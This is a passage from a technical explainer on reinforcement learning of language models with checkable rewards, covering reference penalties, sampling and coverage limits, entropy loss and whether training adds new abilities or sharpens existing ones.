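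The same β affects easy and hard problems very differently. With β = 0.45, the optimal policy is right 90% of the time on a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but only 51% of the time on one that it solves 10% of the time. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate and calculating β from that target and an estimate of the reference model's success rate.

The tie-breaking can also fail. Dymetman constructs a model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a response is valid if its last token repeats the first. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the ideal distribution over the nine valid responses. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three responses that repeat one token throughout, and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Other policies of the same type came much closer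 to the ideal distribution, but they produced valid responses less often, and a small β makes validity outweigh everything else. Giving the policy access to the whole text did not prevent the collapse, because the steep gain from validity early in training still drew it towards a few responses. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a guarantee.

The penalty may also protect abilities that the checker does not test. A reward for correct final answers does not depend on whether the reasoning switches language halfway through, but the penalty discourages such switches because the reference model rarely makes them. However, the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly discourage a model trained on mathematics from becoming worse at writing letters.

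## How the starting model limits what sampling can find

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, and training programs estimate it from a sample of them. A response that is not in the sample adds nothing to the estimate, however high its reward would have been.

Suppose only one response to a prompt is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the model writes it with probability one in a million. A batch of 4,000 responses to that prompt has about a 0.4% chance of containing it. In the other 99.6% of batches every reward is 0, so REINFORCE without a baseline estimates a gradient of exactly zero. The estimate is still right on average. If the response has its own logit, the true slope of expected reward with respect to that logit is about 0.000001. A batch that contains the response once gives an estimate of about 1/4,000, or 0.00025, and 0.4% of 0.00025 is 0.000001.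 But the model needs about 690,000 samples for an even chance of producing the response at least once.

### Prompts whose responses all score the same

In RLOO and GRPO, if every response in a prompt's group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't affect the update, apart from any reference penalty. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of training with checkable rewards, because learning stagnates on problems the model never solves. The table gives the chance that all responses in a group score the same when a checker marks each one right or wrong.

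| Chance of a correct response | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0% |

*DAPO* keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both right and wrong answers. This avoids empty updates, but it also skips the hardest problems. In the experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *DAPO* needed three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms.

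Larger groups of responses are more likely to include a rare success, but the benefit is limited. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the group size from 2 to 256 in *SALT* and found that the responses' gradients largely overlapped. Subtracting the group average cancels what the gradients share, so extra responses strengthen the update only to the extent that their gradients differ.

A related problem remains even with unlimited samples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the exact gradient for a prompt is small whenever its rewards vary little under the policy. With rewards between −1 and 1,

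size of gradient ≤ 6 T M s^(2/3)

where T is the length of the response, M is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward.

The two-token policy that writes AA 99.8% of the time, mentioned earlier, is an example. Its gradient is close to zero even though it earns only half the maximum, and its rewards have a standard deviation of only about 0.04. (The theorem guarantees only that the gradient is below about 1.5, so it is a loose bound here.)

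Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5, two small early models, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts for which rewards were low and hardly varied between responses. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for randomness didn't solve the problem, but a short supervised phase helped a great deal. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with demonstrations for all of them. Unlike REINFORCE, supervised training doesn't have to sample a good response before learning from it.

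### The coverage coefficient

The *coverage coefficient* measures how far the starting model is from the policy that training aims for. With π* as the best policy under the reference penalty, it is

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses

In the two-token example with β = 1, BB has the largest ratio, 0.646/0.3 = 2.15. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.05, π* writes the correct response 99.8% of the time, so C_cov is about 998,000. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) informally describe C_cov as the number of responses that must be drawn from the reference model before a high reward appears by chance.

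They prove that an algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy must, in the worst case, generate at least about

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

responses, up to constants, where R_max is the range of the rewards. The second term reflects the penalty, which limits how much π* can favour any response. With β = 0.1 instead of 0.05, π* writes the one-in-a-million response only 2.2% of the time, and C_cov falls to about 21,600. The search then looks easier only because the target policy makes little use of the correct response.

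The proof hides one good response among many and gives the algorithm a single prompt. The algorithm can sample from the reference model or from any policy that reweights it using d features of the response, but it learns a response's features only by sampling it. It can therefore search blindly through the reweighted policies, which takes exponentially many samples when d is large, or draw from the reference model until the good response appears. The result depends on several conditions:

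- The policies must have the *linear softmax* form, in which the logarithm of the reweighting is a linear function of the d features.
- The number of features must be at least about 1/β³, or 8,000 for β = 0.05. With fewer, the bound has a third term that can be smaller.
- The algorithm must score fewer than an eighth of all possible responses.
- The formal theorem sets R_max = 1 and has exp(1/(2β)) as its second term. For β = 0.05 this is about 22,000, whereas exp(1/β) is 485 million.

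The bound applies to the number of responses generated, not the number scored. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, generates many responses but requests scores only for the informative ones. The number of scores it needs does not grow with C_cov. This helps when scoring requires an expert's time or a slow test, although generating the responses still takes compute.

Exploring one token at a time can also avoid the dependence on coverage of whole responses. Suppose a correct response has 20 tokens, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 after the correct tokens before it. The model would sample the whole response about once in a million attempts, but the right next token half the time. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can restart from any partial response can rely on token-level coverage instead of coverage of whole responses. The proof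 also assumes that the best achievable value of a partial response is a linear function of known features. Without some structure of this kind, a reward at the end doesn't show which partial responses could still lead to a correct one.

### Loss of entropy

Training can make rare responses even rarer. *Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a single token, it is the average of −log π, which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has probability 0.99.

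Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a small update lowers entropy when likely tokens tend to have positive advantages and raises it when unlikely tokens do. Both happen in the two-token example. B is the better first token but has a probability of only 0.4, so entropy at the first token rises until B reaches 0.5 and then falls. After an initial B, the better token already has a probability of 0.75, so entropy falls from the start. Entropy usually falls overall because a pretrained model often favours good tokens already.

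Reusing a batch for several updates speeds up the fall, and the clipping range affects it too. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before PPO stops raising it. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, which leaves unlikely tokens more room to grow. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, inflates the importance ratios on average, so tokens with rising probabilities reach the upper limit too early. Computing the ratios in full precision removes this bias.

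They also propose two methods that adjust the advantages or the clipping range to keep entropy near a target. Policies trained this way performed better and could still learn when moved to a new task. Accuracy was more closely related to entropy over all of training than to entropy at the end, as one would expect if the benefit comes from trying more alternatives during training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, tested whether unusual samples preserve entropy. They added a REINFORCE term to GRPO in two versions. The first sampled responses at the normal temperature but weighted them as if they came from a higher temperature, and entropy stayed stable. The second sampled at the higher temperature but weighted the responses back to the normal one, and entropy collapsed. The average gradient therefore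 mattered more than the particular samples. Their method, based on the first version, beat GRPO by about 20% on average over seven benchmarks.

Weighting can preserve alternatives that the policy still samples, but it cannot reward a response that the policy never samples. The survey by Yang and colleagues also lists novelty bonuses, tree search and curricula as ways to explore. These methods can change which responses the policy tries.

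### Sharpening or new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a checker gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose a base model, the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Across the two problems, pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

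Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

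The table follows one GRPO run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

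After step 150, pass@1 rises by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The model was probably overfitting to a small set of problems by then, which may account for much of the later fall in pass@256. The fall also doesn't occur on every benchmark. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, all six algorithms in the comparison slightly beat the base model at k = 256.

Lucky guesses are another concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. After removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the sample is small.

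Low entropy explains only part of the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but its pass@k stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak reference penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty favours staying close to the base model.

Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is harder to support. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probabilities on average, and found that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model. But one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 1.4%. A response can therefore have low perplexity even if it contains a decisive step that the base model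 would almost never take.

Whether a model "contains" a correct response also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every token some probability, so any response is possible in principle. If training raises the probability of a correct response from one in a million to one in two, it appears to add a new ability when k is 1,000, but to sharpen an existing one when k is 10 million. Yue and colleagues accept that enough random typing would solve any problem, and they use a practical k.

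Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked directly for the decisive steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated each response with the base model, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first.

| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
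| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same start, then the base model's first choice where the two differ | 14.7 |
| Trained model's first choice where the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The replacements affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model can evidently produce most of a solution once something else makes certain choices. But responses averaged over 6,000 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per response. Making the base model favour its own most probable responses more strongly gave no consistent gain on these problems, which counts against the simplest version of the sharpening view. The mixture also solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so much of the gain in accuracy doesn't require the same loss of variety.

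These results do not establish an upper limit for present systems, because the models are small, the runs were mostly short by current standards, and each problem allowed a single response without tools. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model, and suggested better exploration and interaction over several turns.

### Moving the starting point

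Foster and colleagues' lower bound covers one search for a good response to one prompt, from one reference model, with only a score for each complete response. Yuan and Xie treat the bound as evidence of a capability ceiling and propose compact states as a way past it, but practical training can change all of the bound's conditions.

The reference model can change during a long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that continuing a run unchanged could make scores on programming problems drop sharply, while replacing the reference model with the current policy and resetting the optimiser allowed further progress. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the best policy after one round writes the correct response 2.2% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the best policy in the next round writes it 99.8% of the time. Replacing the reference changes the best policy,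 but training still has to find the correct response in the first round.

Training on easier problems can help a model find its first correct solution to a harder one. Suppose a problem needs two steps and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts, so it solves the whole problem once in a million. Practice on separate problems that need only one of the steps might raise each success rate to 50%. If the model can combine the steps it has learned, it would then solve the whole problem 25% of the time. It would need a few thousand samples to find a correct solution, including the practice, instead of about a million.

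The evidence is mixed on whether training models on separate skills is enough for them to combine those skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they often scored above 69% on those skills but struggled with problems that combined them. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising data-structure tasks separately was not enough to teach models to combine the skills.

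A few combined examples in the supervised data can determine whether reinforcement learning improves a model's ability to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After supervised training that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning substantially improved results on chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in the supervised data, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts. *Select and Improve* notes a tension with a 2025 result by Yuan, Chen and others, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same kind of string-editing tasks as that 2025 study and also found large gains on new combinations after supervised training had taught the parts.

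Different starting success rates could explain much of this disagreement. A model that gets each of four steps right 30% of the time completes the whole chain 0.8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 41% of the time. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string operations. A supervised warm-up on combined operations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half the token budget. On a simpler set of operations, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning.

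A stronger model can also supply the missing responses. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. Cai, Fang and colleagues needed far less help from a teacher in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

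The models solved 226 of the 538 cases that their base versions had failed, but failed 38 that the base versions had solved. Some base scores look suspiciously low. One of the five models, a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length, solved only 17% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. If a length limit cut off its answers, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. The result also depends on the teacher, so it shows that a little outside information can help models solve many more problems, not that reinforcement learning found the solutions unaided.

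Tools change which response the model has to find. A model may almost never write out the product of two 12-digit numbers correctly, but it may often write a line of code that computes it. Richer feedback also helps. If a program fails a test and the model can read the error message, the model can repair its first attempt instead of having to write a fully correct program by chance.
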